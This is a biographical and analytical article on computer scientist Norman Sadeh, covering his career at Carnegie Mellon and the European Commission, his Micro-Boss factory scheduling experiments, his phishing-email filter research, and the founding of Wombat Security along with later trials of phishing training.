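# Norman Sadeh: from AI scheduling research to privacy engineering at Carnegie Mellon

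## Education, posts, degree programs and honors

Norman Sadeh is a Belgian American computer scientist and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He works on privacy, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence, and he co-directs the university's master's degree in privacy engineering. In 2008 he co-founded Wombat Security Technologies, which sold training against phishing (messages that pose as a trusted source to obtain passwords or get harmful software installed). The security firm Proofpoint bought Wombat for $225 million in 2018.

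Sadeh has worked in fields that few people combine. He began with AI programs that draw up factory schedules, working out which machine should do which job and when. In the late 1990s he helped run a European research program in e-commerce. Since then he has mostly studied how people deal with security and privacy on computers and phones, and his recent software helps people decide which apps may have which data. Most of this work involves AI. Most accounts of his career rely on biographies supplied by him or his employers, so they are worth checking against other documents where those exist.

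### Education and first post

Sadeh's first degree, from the Free University of Brussels, was an *Ingénieur Civil Physicien*, roughly a combined bachelor's and master's in electrical engineering and applied physics. The French title suggests that he attended the French-speaking one of the two universities with that name. A fellowship from the Belgian American Educational Foundation then helped him attend the University of Southern California for a master's in computer science. Les Gasser supervised his work there on multi-agent planning and scheduling, where several programs, each with its own information and goals, must produce a workable common plan.

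Carnegie Mellon admitted him to its PhD program in computer science in 1987, and Mark S. Fox became his adviser. According to an older Carnegie Mellon biography, his doctoral subject was artificial intelligence, with a minor in operations research, the mathematics of allocating limited resources. In his thesis, *Look Ahead Techniques for Micro-Opportunistic Job Shop Scheduling* (Sadeh-Koniecpol, 1991), dated March 1991, he developed ways for a scheduling program to predict which jobs will compete for the same machine. He had dropped the second half of his surname by the time of a later technical report, *Micro-Opportunistic Scheduling* (Sadeh, 1994), so a search under one name can miss work under the other.

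He joined the faculty of CMU's Robotics Institute in 1991 as an assistant research professor and later became an associate research professor. With colleagues, he founded and directed a planning and scheduling research group. According to the group's Robotics Institute page, *Intelligent Coordination and Logistics Laboratory*, the two main customers for such work were manufacturers, who had to become more agile as their industries globalized, and the military, which had to coordinate more with smaller budgets and fewer people.

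### The European Commission

In the late 1990s Sadeh took leave from CMU to work for the European Commission in Brussels. He started as a program manager in ESPRIT, the EU's information technology research program, then became chief scientist of "New methods of work and electronic commerce", a new program he had helped set up.

The EU funds research through multi-year framework programs. The Fifth Framework Programme covered 1998 to 2002, and one of its four thematic programs dealt with information society technologies. Sadeh's "key action" was the second of four in that program, and Commission documents usually call it Key Action II. His biographies put its budget at 550 million euros. The official figure was 547 million of the program's 3,600 million, according to *Council adopts specific programme on user-friendly information society*, a notice from CORDIS, the EU's research information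 service. That made it the smallest of the four key actions, with about 15% of the money.

The biographies are right about the budget, but it covered the whole period to 2002, and Sadeh was chief scientist for about two years of it. In *e-Europe and the IST Programme*, Rosalie Zobel, the Commission director in charge of the key action, wrote that by 2000 the Commission had selected 170 projects for a total of more than 200 million euros. According to Personal Democracy's *Norman Sadeh*, a speaker's biography from about 2012, the program led to over 200 projects with about 1,000 companies and universities. The two counts are compatible because further rounds of funding were still to come when Zobel wrote.

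Each year the Commission issued a work program listing the topics on which research groups could apply for money. The 1999 list, which appears in Cheshire Henbury's *IST Programme Key Action II*, an archived conference page, has eleven topics, ranging from knowledge management and workplace design to online marketplaces, electronic payment and digital identification. One topic, on networks of cooperating companies, includes tools for "co-operative planning and scheduling of resources", which is very close to Sadeh's earlier work at the Robotics Institute.

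The Commission rearranged the list for 2000. Gerard Comyn presented the draft to delegates. According to CORDIS's *Presentation of the IST Work Programme 2000*, the main change for this key action was a shift of emphasis to the medium and long term. Mobile commerce also received its own topic. In Cheshire Henbury's copy of the 2000 list, applicants were to develop services that respond to the user's time, location or task. Under trust and security, the list includes technologies that would let people "consciously and effectively manage" their privacy, for example by using a service anonymously or under a pseudonym, or by having it generate less personal data.

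Mobile services and personal control over privacy became Sadeh's two main subjects after he left Brussels. He may well have influenced these passages, since organizing the research priorities was part of his job, but the work programs are unsigned and the mobile topic recombined themes from three topics on the 1999 list. A paper he wrote with Zobel in *e-Business and e-Work* is better evidence of his views. They reviewed the key action's first three years and set out what they considered the hard research problems. A central one was "context-awareness", meaning software that can work out what a person is doing, with whom and why, and then offer services that fit. They thought this would take much more than better sensors. The software would need to reason about people's goals, and exchanging such information while respecting privacy would require new standards. They also attributed the low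 level of online shopping in Europe to fear of fraud and to products that were too hard to use.

As chief scientist, Sadeh organized the program's priorities and contributed to EU policy on the internet, e-commerce, security and privacy, but the legal limits on the role were fairly tight. The Council decision behind the program, in the text on the legal site LawPlayer, made the Commission responsible for running it and set a formal procedure for the most important steps, including drawing up the work program, setting the content of calls for proposals and approving any project that was to receive 1.5 million euros or more. Under these rules, no chief scientist could fix the priorities or award a large grant alone. Through drafting, he probably influenced what the EU asked researchers to work on much more than who got the money.

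Two of his later biographies, Privacy Conference 2018's *Norman Sadeh* and the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Norman Sadeh, CIPT*, add that the program at the time included all pan-European research on cybersecurity and privacy. The work programs partly support this, since information security had its own section in both years. It is harder to confirm that the program included all such research, because the key action for essential technologies and infrastructures had well over twice the budget, and some security research could easily have fallen under it.

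The usual dates for Sadeh's time as chief scientist are 1998 to 2000. The start date fits the official record. Zobel was due to present a draft work program at a Dublin workshop in June 1998, according to CORDIS, and the Council adopted the parent program on January 25, 1999, so Sadeh would have arrived while the plans were still taking shape. The end date is less certain. Sierra, Wooldridge and colleagues (2000), which he co-authored, lists him at the Commission in Brussels, consistent with the usual dates. But the paper by Zobel and Sadeh also lists him there, and it dates from about September 2001, since it describes a summit of March 2000 as "eighteen months ago". He may have kept a connection after he left, or the paper may carry an old affiliation. The biographies consistently give two years, and 1998 to 2000 is a reasonable approximation.

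### Return to Carnegie Mellon and *M-Commerce*

After returning to Pittsburgh, Sadeh moved from the Robotics Institute to the Institute for Software Research, now the Software and Societal Systems Department. A short biography from those years at AAAI, an association of AI researchers, describes him as an associate professor working on mobile commerce, supply chains, software agents and the semantic web (web data in a form that programs can interpret). He later became a full professor.

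He set up two laboratories. In the e-Supply Chain Management Lab, he extended his older interests from the single factory to its chain of suppliers and customers. He also helped design and launch an international competition in which teams enter programs that trade with one another in a simulated supply chain. The competition drew over 120 entries from 60 teams in 21 countries in its first five years, according to Carnegie Mellon University. In the Mobile Commerce Lab, he took up the newer subject from Brussels and did much of his research on phones and privacy. Besides Wombat, he co-founded a smaller company, Zipano Technologies, to sell privacy controls for services that use a person's location or situation.

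His 2002 book *M-Commerce: Technologies, Services, and Business Models* treats commerce on mobile phones as a business problem as much as a technical one. It explains the technologies of the day, including WAP (an early standard for bringing web content to phones), third-generation networks and mobile payment. It also covers the services these might support, the changing roles of the companies involved and likely future trends.

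According to the Personal Democracy biography, the book was a best seller that "anticipated many of the developments" of the next ten years. That is promotional language, and WAP soon faded, but the broader expectation that phones would become a main route to online services has held up very well. The people Sadeh had worked with in Brussels commonly expected this too. In 2000 Zobel was already predicting that more people would soon reach the internet from a mobile device than from a PC. The book is therefore better evidence that Sadeh recognized early where his own research should go than of his seeing something others had missed.

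### Degree programs

Over the next decade Sadeh helped found several graduate programs at CMU. The first, a PhD in Societal Computing, began in 2003 as Computation, Organizations and Society, and he co-directed it until 2013. It trains computer scientists to study computing together with the organizations and societies that use it. An MBA track run jointly by the Tepper School of Business and the School of Computer Science followed in 2005. It was first called Technology Leadership and later Technology Strategy and Product Management, and he directed it until 2017. He also co-founded a one-year master's program in product management. The dates in ExpertFile's current profile, *Norman Sadeh*, agree with those in other accounts.

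In 2012 Sadeh co-founded the master's in privacy engineering, the program closest to his present work. He has co-directed it with Lorrie Cranor, a CMU professor who studies how people use privacy and security tools. Privacy engineering means building privacy requirements into the design and testing of products. It is technical work done alongside legal compliance, which lawyers usually can't do and many software engineers have never learned. For example, if a company's lawyers conclude that its app may not share a user's location without consent, somebody has to find every piece of code that reads the location, including code from outside suppliers, design a consent screen that people understand, and test before each release that the app behaves as promised.

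To prepare for that job, students take courses in privacy law and policy, in building privacy into software, and in designing tools that ordinary people can use. They finish with a capstone project on a practical privacy problem for an outside client. The degree is now one of a wide range of CMU graduate programs in cybersecurity and privacy. CyLab, the university's security and privacy institute, describes these programs in *Explore graduate cybersecurity and privacy programs at Carnegie Mellon University* (2026) as combining technical training with business, policy and social questions.

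Geetika Gopi began in cybersecurity, finished the privacy engineering degree in 2023 and went to Amazon as a senior AI privacy specialist. She now leads the team she joined, according to Tricia Miller Klapheke's *How Privacy Engineering is Shaping the Age of AI* (*The Link*, 2026). The team evaluates AI systems that affect Amazon's employees, job candidates and temporary workers. Before each system is deployed, a panel of lawyers, AI experts and psychologists checks whether it complies with privacy and AI regulations around the world. The idea that privacy could be a technical and operational problem drew Gopi to the field, and she says CMU was then the only institution in the world with a formal education in it. *The Link* is the school's own magazine and naturally features graduates who have done well, so her career shows what the degree can lead to but not how graduates typically fare.

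The magazine's fall 2026 issue also has the school's new name, the Kenneth C. Griffin School of Computer Science. The same school appears in older documents about Sadeh as CMU's School of Computer Science.

### Honors

Sadeh's honors come from companies, professional bodies and academic conferences, and nearly all of them concern privacy or security.

| Year | Awarding body | Honor |
|---|---|---|
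| 2005 | IBM Research | Best Faculty Privacy Award |
| 2010, 2013, 2015, 2016, 2017, 2021 | Google | Faculty Research Awards |
| 2016 | International Association of Privacy Professionals, at the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS) | IAPP SOUPS Privacy Award |
| 2018 | Pittsburgh Venture Capital Association | Outstanding Entrepreneur of the Year, for his work at Wombat |
| 2019 | Mozilla Foundation | Mozilla Research Award |
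| 2023 | International Conference on Web and Social Media | Test of Time Award, for Livehoods |
| 2025 | Symposium on Usable Security and Privacy (USEC) | Test of Time Award, for work on Android permission screens |

The Google and Mozilla awards are research funding, so they mostly reflect what a company or foundation wanted to see done next. Conferences give Test of Time awards to older papers that have proved influential, so Sadeh's two are stronger evidence of his standing among other researchers. He shares both with co-authors.

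Livehoods, the subject of the first, used social media data to map how people move around and divide up a city. It is the only item in the table that has little to do with privacy or security. Accounts differ on whether its award came in 2022 or 2023. The dated list of his honors has 2023. The paper appeared in 2012, so 2022 may just be ten years added to the publication date.

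## Simulation experiments on factory scheduling, 1991–1994

Sadeh's first research problem was job-shop scheduling, which many factories face every day. A job shop makes different products on shared machines. Each order, or job, consists of operations such as cutting, drilling and painting, some of which must come before others. Each operation takes a certain time on a certain machine, which can do only one at a time. The customer expects the job by a due date. A schedule gives every operation a start time. With a bad schedule, jobs either finish late or start so early that money is tied up in half-finished goods.

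Job shop scheduling is NP-hard, and exact solutions are impractical for all but small cases because every known method that guarantees the best schedule can become extremely slow as the number of jobs grows. If 20 jobs each visit five machines once, there are about 10<sup>92</sup> ways to order the work, though many would violate the required sequence of operations. Practical schedulers therefore rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually give good schedules but don't guarantee the best one.

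In the early 1990s, most factories that planned by computer used material requirements planning software, which worked backward from due dates using standard lead times and ignored how busy the machines were. Planners often added safety margins to compensate, which left excess inventory in the shop.

### From bottlenecks to single operations

Sadeh drew on two earlier lines of work. One was constraint-directed scheduling, which his adviser, Mark Fox, had developed in his own 1983 thesis. This method uses the limits on machines, times and task order to guide the search for a schedule, instead of only checking a finished schedule against them.

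The other line of research was bottleneck scheduling. OPT, a system that Eliyahu Goldratt and his colleagues introduced around 1980, first made a rough schedule that ignored machine capacity, to see which machines would be overloaded. It then scheduled those machines carefully and fitted everything else around them. OPIS, by Stephen Smith, Peng Si Ow and colleagues, also looked for bottlenecks again as the schedule filled up, but it typically had to schedule all or much of a bottleneck machine's work before it could move to another machine.

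Sadeh thought this was too coarse, because bottlenecks move. For example, a tight schedule on one machine may require many jobs to pass through the preceding machine in a short period, which can then become the worse bottleneck. His scheduler, Micro-Boss, schedules one operation at a time and measures the bottlenecks again after each one. He called this "micro-opportunistic" and the older approach "macro-opportunistic".

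### How Micro-Boss works

Micro-Boss tries to minimize the sum of two costs. Sadeh defined them in his 1994 report on the system. If a job has due date *dd* and finishes at time *C*, then

tardiness cost = *tard* × max(0, *C* − *dd*)

where *tard* is the cost of each unit of time by which the job is late. Inventory cost depends on how early the work begins. Each operation *i* can add materials or processing costs, on which the factory pays *inv*<sub>*i*</sub> per unit of time from the operation's start, *st*<sub>*i*</sub>, until the job leaves:

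inventory cost = Σ *inv*<sub>*i*</sub> × [max(*C*, *dd*) − *st*<sub>*i*</sub>]

The formula uses the max because a job that finishes early is still held until its due date. The cost of a schedule is the sum of both costs over all jobs.

The program builds the schedule in a loop:

1. Rule out start times that earlier decisions have made impossible.
2. If some operation has no possible time left, backtrack by undoing the latest decision and trying something else.
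3. If an operation has only one possible time left, schedule it there immediately.
4. Otherwise, estimate the demand for each machine over time and find the highest peak.
5. Schedule the operation that contributes most to that peak, and return to step 1.

The first step also reserves time that an operation is bound to need. Suppose an operation lasts five hours and must start between 2 and 4 o'clock. Whenever it starts, it will occupy the machine from 4 to 7, so no other operation can use the machine during those hours.

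The demand estimate in step 4 is the heart of the method. For each start time *τ* still open to an operation, the program estimates how much more the job would cost than at its best remaining time. It then gives each start time a subjective probability *σ*(*τ*), with higher values for cheaper times. These are guesses about where the operation will end up in the final schedule. An operation of length *du* is running at time *t* if it started less than *du* earlier, so its demand for its machine is

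*D*(*t*) = Σ *σ*(*τ*), summed over start times with *t* − *du* < *τ* ≤ *t*

The machine's demand curve is the sum of the demand of all unscheduled operations that need it. A value of 1.5 means that, on average, 1.5 operations would need a machine that can process only one at a time.

The operation that contributes most to the highest peak is the one most likely to lose its good start times if competing operations are scheduled first, so Micro-Boss schedules it while many options remain. To choose the start time, the program treats the conflict as a smaller problem on a single machine, runs several versions of a procedure by Ow and Thomas Morton, and uses the result with the lowest cost.

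### A four-job example

Sadeh illustrated the method with four jobs, comprising 12 operations on five machines. Machine R2 is the only one that all four jobs need.

Job 2 needs seven units of time on R1 and then five on R2, and it is due at time 14, so its best start on R2 is 9. If it starts there at 10, it finishes one unit late, which costs 20 more. Its inventory cost stays the same because the work on R1 can also start one unit later. If it starts on R2 at 8, the work on R1 has to start one unit earlier, which adds 5 in inventory cost. Starting a unit late therefore costs four times as much as starting a unit early, so the probabilities of R2 start times fall faster after 9 than before it.

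At the start, demand for R2 peaks at 1.79. It averages 1.58 over the critical interval, from time 4 to time 8, and job 1's operation accounts for 63% of that. Job 1's longest chain of operations takes all 12 time units before its due date, so any delay makes it late, at a cost of 20 per unit. Micro-Boss schedules the job's R2 operation from time 2 to time 8. The job's first operation, on R1, can then run only from time 0 to time 2, so the program schedules it next.

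The program next schedules job 2 on R2 from 9 to 14, which fixes that job's work on R1 in the same way. Jobs 4 and 3 take the remaining time on R2. Once seven of the 12 operations are scheduled, the others no longer compete for machines, and the program finishes without backtracking.

| Job | Due | Finished | Cost per unit late | Tardiness cost | Inventory cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 20 | 0 | 48 |
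| 2 | 14 | 14 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 9 | 20 | 5 | 55 | 6 |
| 4 | 18 | 17 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Total | | | | 55 | 125 |

The schedule has a total cost of 180. Job 3 is 11 units late, but it has the lowest delay cost of any job. Letting it use R2 before job 4 would have left the total unchanged. Job 3's tardiness cost would have fallen by 15, while job 4's tardiness cost would have risen by 20 and its inventory cost would have fallen by 5.

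In *Micro-Boss*, Sadeh (1991) ran an earlier version of the program on the same example. That version estimated a lower peak of 1.49 and scheduled the operations in a somewhat different order, but it arrived at the same schedule. The exact probabilities don't seem to matter much for a problem this small.

### Tests on 80 generated problems

For larger tests, Sadeh randomly generated 80 problems, each with 20 jobs and 100 operations on five machines. Each of the eight sets of ten had one or two major bottlenecks and due dates that were either tight or loose and either close together or spread out. On average, tardiness cost five times as much as inventory. The 1994 version of Micro-Boss took 10 to 15 seconds per problem on a workstation of the time and almost never had to backtrack.

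Sadeh first compared Micro-Boss with dispatch rules, which many shops use to set priorities, such as "do the job with the earliest due date first". He tested 39 combinations of six rules, different policies for releasing jobs to the shop floor and different parameter settings, and took the best of the 39 schedules for each problem. Micro-Boss's schedules still cost 20% less overall and were cheaper in all eight sets of problems.

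Sadeh's "best of 39" was a fairly demanding standard of comparison. Twelve of the combinations were best on at least one problem, so a factory that had to pick one in advance would usually have done worse.

Accounts differ on the size of the gain. *Knowledge-Based Logistics Planning* (Muscettola, Roth and colleagues, 1994), a final project report that Sadeh co-wrote, puts it at close to 25%. The more detailed account gives reductions of about 20% in tardiness costs and 23% in inventory costs, so the total can't have fallen by more than about 23%. The higher figure may come from a later version of the program, but if it doesn't, 20% is the better number.

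Two further experiments tested parts of Micro-Boss's design. In one, Sadeh compared it with two schedulers that could commit to up to four or up to eight operations on a bottleneck before measuring demand again. Both produced more expensive schedules than Micro-Boss, and the eight-operation version's were the most expensive. In the other, he removed the cost weighting from the demand curves. Schedules made with the weighting cost over 15% less overall. They cost 3% to 22% less in seven of the eight sets and 5% more in the eighth. All of the savings came from reduced tardiness, while inventory costs rose by 0.6%.

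Sadeh built the rival opportunistic schedulers himself and gave them the same pruning, backtracking and demand curves as Micro-Boss. The real OPIS used its own methods for repairing conflicts. He argued that copying those would have taken a long time and made the result depend on the quality of the repairs. His approach was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of committing to several operations at once, and the steady decline in performance as that number rose from one to four to eight is good evidence for his main idea. It is much weaker evidence that Micro-Boss would have beaten OPIS. In the 1991 tests, his rival scheduler failed to solve 11 of the 80 problems within the search limit, and he had to leave those out of the comparison.

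The simulations also left out much of what makes factories hard to schedule. Every job was known in advance, operations took as long as planned, and no machine broke down. Sadeh knew this and was developing a way to handle small disruptions with quick local rules and send larger ones back to Micro-Boss, which would remove the affected operations and schedule them again. He also wanted planners to be able to move operations by hand, because the computer model might never include details such as a worker's preference for demanding tasks in the morning. The experiments on the 80 problems did not test either feature.

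The tests also do not show how close the schedules came to the best possible ones. Muscettola and colleagues had such a figure for part of the system. On 1,920 single-machine problems with setup times, a newer procedure for scheduling a bottleneck came within 5% to 10% of the optimum. Errors on single machines could still add up across a whole shop.

### Simpler methods on his deadline problems

Sadeh created a second benchmark of 60 smaller problems, each with 10 jobs and 50 operations. These had hard deadlines and no costs, so a scheduler only had to find a schedule that met every deadline. *Variable and Value Ordering Heuristics for Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Sadeh and Fox, 1991) addressed this version of job shop scheduling. Other researchers soon used the 60 problems, and their results were less favorable to complicated methods.

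Smith and Cheng (1993), in *Slack-Based Heuristics for Constraint Satisfaction Scheduling*, replaced the demand curves with a much simpler calculation. The first author was the same Stephen Smith who had worked on OPIS. Their program decided which of two operations should use a machine first, without fixing exact start times. If *i* goes before *j*, the time to spare is

slack = latest finish of *j* − earliest start of *i* − the two durations

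The program looked for the pair of operations with the least slack in either order, and chose the order that left more slack. It never backtracked, and it solved 56 of the 60 problems. The method in Sadeh's thesis solved 52, and common dispatch rules solved between 42 and 47.

Sadeh, Katia Sycara and Yalin Xiong had meanwhile improved his method with better ways of recovering from dead ends, and the new version solved all 60 problems. A refined slack rule, which also considered how similar the slack was in the two orders, solved all 60 too. Smith and Cheng chose the rule's settings by trying several on the same problems, so its perfect score slightly overstates how well it works.

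The refined rule took 0.3 seconds per problem, and Sadeh's improved method took 128 seconds. Part of this gap comes from the programming language, since Smith and Cheng used C and Sadeh used Lisp, which was slower. Micro-Boss became about 100 times faster when Sadeh later rewrote it in C++ and simplified how it computed demand.

Crawford and Baker went further in their 1994 paper, *Experimental Results on the Application of Satisfiability Algorithms to Scheduling Problems*, and used no scheduling heuristic. Their program made random choices about which operation should go first, worked out what followed from each choice, and started again whenever it reached a contradiction. It solved all 60 problems in every run, after an average of 64 restarts. They concluded that the problems have a great many solutions and, with the right encoding, are "not that difficult".

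This makes the benchmark a poor test of how clever a scheduler is. Sadeh's original method failed on eight of the problems, apparently because it made early mistakes that simple backtracking couldn't undo in time. A random program that restarts doesn't get stuck this way. There is similar evidence from Wim Nuijten's SOLVE scheduler, which combined heavy pruning with a partly random choice of the next operation. It clearly outperformed Sadeh's heuristics, even with the same pruning added to them. But the two programs also backtracked differently, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the heuristics.

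Simpler methods therefore matched Sadeh's on hard deadlines with much less computation. But finding a schedule that meets the deadlines is a different task from finding a low-cost one, and Smith and Cheng said that for cost problems they would need to replace slack with a measure of cost and find another way to prune. Measuring competition for machines also remained useful. In *Beyond Contention* (1997), Beck, Davenport and colleagues, including Fox, extended it to estimate the probability of breaking a constraint, and their versions did as well as existing heuristics or better on job shop problems.

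The same year, Beck and Davenport, again with Fox, criticized scheduling researchers for relying too heavily on benchmarks and for comparing whole programs without identifying which part caused the difference in results. The first criticism applies to Sadeh's 80-problem study, but the second applies less because he varied the number of operations per decision and the cost weighting separately.

### Factories, armies and supply chains

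In his 1994 report, Sadeh also cited some evidence from outside simulation. The Finnish steel company Rautaruukki and the Helsinki University of Technology had adapted an earlier version of his heuristics to schedule a steel rolling mill. Two American companies, Carnegie Group and LB&M Associates, used variations of the heuristics in software for planning US Army transportation and ammunition distribution. These cases show that others found the ideas worth adapting to quite different problems, but Sadeh gave no performance figures for them.

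The most substantial factory figures come from the defense company Raytheon's plant in Andover, Massachusetts, which assembled printed circuit boards in a shop with about 150 machines and other resources and over 20,000 operations a month. According to the Robotics Institute's page on Sadeh's project, a customized version of Micro-Boss improved due date performance there by more than 50%, cut lead times by 55% to 60% and reduced inventory by 20% to 30%, depending on load.

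Those gains are much larger than in the simulations, which is plausible if the plant's previous scheduling was worse than the best of 39 dispatch rules. But the page doesn't describe the earlier system or how anyone measured the improvement, and "depending on load conditions" sounds more like a test under several scenarios than a record of normal production. In the summer of 1997, Raytheon put the system into a machine shop with over 150 work centers and about as many staff, and said it intended to use it at three more sites, which is the clearest sign of practical success. Sadeh's group also adapted Micro-Boss for blending and packaging with Mitsubishi.

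By then he was also studying how separate companies affect one another. In *Modeling Supply Chain Dynamics* (1998), Jayashankar Swaminathan, Stephen Smith and Sadeh described a library of software agents representing retailers, manufacturers, transporters and other parts of a supply chain. A company could assemble these into a simulation of its own supply chain and test a change, such as a new inventory policy, without writing a model from scratch.

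## Phishing experiments and the founding of Wombat Security

By 2006 Sadeh was also working on phishing. He and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon built a filter to catch phishing emails before anyone read them. A second group at the university, which included Lorrie Cranor, the human-computer interaction researcher Jason Hong and the doctoral student Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, tried to teach people to recognize the emails that got through. Members of both groups contributed to the technology that Wombat later licensed from the university.

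### A filter for phishing emails

A spam filter can learn that a word like "Viagra" is a bad sign, but a phishing email copies the wording of a real bank or shop. Fette, Sadeh and Tomasic (2007), in *Learning to Detect Phishing Emails*, therefore looked for signs of deception instead. Ian Fette was a PhD student, and Anthony Tomasic was a CMU computer scientist. Their filter, PILFER, used ten features of each email. Seven were yes-or-no questions:

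| Feature | Phishing emails | Legitimate emails |
|---|---|---|
| A link leads to a numeric internet address instead of a name | 45% | 0.06% |
| A link leads to a domain registered less than about 60 days earlier | 12% | 1% |
| A link displays one address but leads to another | 51% | 0.1% |
| A "click here" link leads away from the site that most links go to | 18% | 0.8% |
| The email uses HTML, the formatting language of web pages | 93% | 6% |
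| The email contains JavaScript | 10% | 2% |
| An ordinary spam filter marks it as spam | 87% | 0.1% |

The other three were the number of links, the number of different domains they led to, and the largest number of dots in any one link. Dots matter because attackers often put a bank's name at the front of a long address that belongs to someone else. From these features, the program learned ten decision trees that together classified each email.

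The researchers tested PILFER on about 860 phishing emails and 6,950 legitimate ones from public collections, each time training it on nine-tenths of the emails and testing it on the rest. It caught about 96% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 0.13% of the legitimate ones. SpamAssassin, a popular free spam filter, caught 87% after similar training, with almost the same rate of false alarms. PILFER used SpamAssassin's verdict as one of its ten features. Without that feature, it caught about 92% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 0.22% of the legitimate ones.

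A false-alarm rate of 0.13% sounds negligible, but offices receive far more legitimate email than phishing. Suppose 1,000 employees receive 50,000 legitimate emails and 100 phishing emails a day:

false alarms = 0.0013 × 50,000 = 65

phishing emails caught = 0.964 × 100 ≈ 96

About 40% of the emails the filter blocked would then be real messages. In the test, only about 1% of the blocked emails were real, because one email in nine was phishing. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 1% would block 500 real messages a day in the same office, about five for every phishing email it caught.

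The test data also had problems. The legitimate emails came from collections made in 2002 and 2003, and very few of them used HTML, so PILFER may partly have learned to recognize which collection an email came from rather than whether it was phishing. Fette and colleagues acknowledged that the data might not resemble normal inboxes, but they expected better results on live email because many phishing sites had vanished before the test. They could find registration dates for only 505 of the 870 domains, which weakened one of their features. It is hard to say which problem mattered more without a trial on live email, which they were planning.

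### Training people with simulated attacks

Kumaraguru developed embedded training in his doctoral research with Cranor, Hong, Alessandro Acquisti and others. Their system, PhishGuru, sends people a simulated phishing email and shows anyone who clicks on the link a short comic strip that explains the trick and how to avoid it. The researchers thought people would pay more attention just after making a mistake. In one laboratory experiment, people who saw the comic after clicking spent an average of 97 seconds on it, while people who received the same comic as an ordinary email spent 37 seconds.

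The team ran a larger trial at Carnegie Mellon in November and December 2008. They invited over 21,000 students, faculty and staff, and 515 volunteered. The researchers randomly assigned 172 volunteers to a control group and the rest to receive one or two training messages. Over 28 days, everyone received seven simulated phishing emails and three legitimate ones from the university's security office. The researchers varied the order of the phishing emails so that an unusually easy one couldn't distort the results for a particular day.

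Blair, Cranor and Kumaraguru (2009), in *Results from "Help Us Protect the Carnegie Mellon Community from Identity Theft"*, reported that on the first day, 52.3% of the control group and 48.4% of the training groups clicked. On day 28, the figures were 44.2% and 24.5%. This is a fair comparison of the whole policy because the training groups include people who never clicked on a training email and so never saw the comic. Training also reduced the share who went on to enter a username and password on day 28, from 31% to 17%. It didn't make people noticeably less likely to click on the legitimate emails.

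The researchers concluded that two training messages were better than one, but the evidence for this is weaker. On day 28, the two-message group clicked slightly more often than the one-message group. The benefit appeared among people who had clicked on both day 0 and day 14, a much smaller group.

This was a well-designed trial with a large effect. But its participants had volunteered for a study about identity theft, it lasted only four weeks, and two of the researchers, Cranor and Hong, were founders of the company commercializing PhishGuru. Sadeh, the third founder, is not credited with the trial. His published contribution was on filtering, but his filter paper thanks Cranor, Hong, Kumaraguru and Acquisti, so the two groups knew each other's work.

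### Wombat Security Technologies

Sadeh, Cranor and Hong founded Wombat in 2008, and Sadeh was its first chief executive. Joe Ferrara, an experienced technology executive, succeeded him in 2011. Sadeh was chairman and chief scientist when the company was sold.

Wombat began with phishing and expanded into training on smartphones, USB drives, social networks and other everyday risks. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Proofpoint Acquires CMU spinoff Wombat Security for $225 Million*, Wombat's modules gave short practical advice and quizzes about everyday situations. Another product used machine learning to prioritize the suspicious emails that employees reported to security staff. Wombat hired so many people from CMU that some early investors worried, but it later opened offices in Denver and London.

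Proofpoint completed its purchase of Wombat in March 2018, the year Sadeh won his entrepreneur award. Sadeh said the research had "effectively created an entirely new segment in the cybersecurity industry". The university called simulated phishing the de facto industry standard and said it could "drastically reduce susceptibility" to attacks when combined with follow-up training.

The price is strong evidence of demand for the training but much weaker evidence that it works, since employers also buy it to satisfy regulators and insurers. The US health department, for example, recommends monthly phishing simulations for medium and large healthcare organizations. Employers can also misjudge the results. When a run of test emails is easier to spot, fewer employees fall for them, and an employer can easily mistake this for improvement.

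### Larger trials

The first very large trial came from ETH Zurich. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. The company worked in logistics, finance, transport and IT, and its staff ranged from accountants to shop workers. Each employee received eight simulated phishing emails. Half saw a training page if they took a dangerous action, such as entering a password or enabling macros (small programs) in an attachment, and the other half saw no training.

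The trained half did worse, clicking 3,593 times against the other half's 3,087 and taking 2,730 dangerous actions against 2,155. Each half received about 59,000 emails, so the rate of dangerous actions was roughly 4.6% with training and 3.7% without. One possible reason is that the training gave employees a false sense of security. Among survey respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe. But only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited to take the survey completed it, so this evidence is only suggestive. Employees could also close the page without reading it, and the trial didn't test compulsory training.

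Warnings worked far better. Employees who saw a short warning above the simulated emails clicked 64% less often than those who saw none. The company already knew which emails to mark, whereas a real filter has to detect them and can be wrong. Even so, because warnings depend on software to detect suspicious emails, the result favors the side of the research that Sadeh had worked on himself.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) tested 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months in 2023. It compared a control group, which saw only an error page after clicking, with groups shown four kinds of training page. These were either static or interactive, and gave either general advice or advice about the email the person had just fallen for. All four used or adapted material from Proofpoint, which had owned Wombat for about five years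 by then. The trial therefore comes quite close to testing what Wombat's business had become, though the pages may draw little on the original comics.

Across all the emails, the training groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The effect was statistically significant but small compared with the differences between emails. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake Outlook password reset, while almost 31% clicked on a fake change to the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of the employees clicked at least once.

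| Trial | Participants | Length | Outcome | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair and colleagues | 515 university volunteers | 28 days | Clicks on the final day | 20 points lower |
| Lain and colleagues | 14,733 company employees | 15 months | Dangerous actions across all emails | About 1 point higher |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 healthcare employees | 8 months | Clicks across all emails | 1.7 points lower |

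Ho and colleagues suggest that many of the positive early results came from laboratories or from studies without proper controls. They cite the CMU trial among the laboratory studies, but it had a random control group and used people's real inboxes. Their other explanation, attention, better explains why the CMU trial found a much larger effect. At UC San Diego Health, over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who had signed up to help protect their university from identity theft probably read more carefully. The CMU emails also fooled about half of their recipients at the start, which left much more room for improvement.

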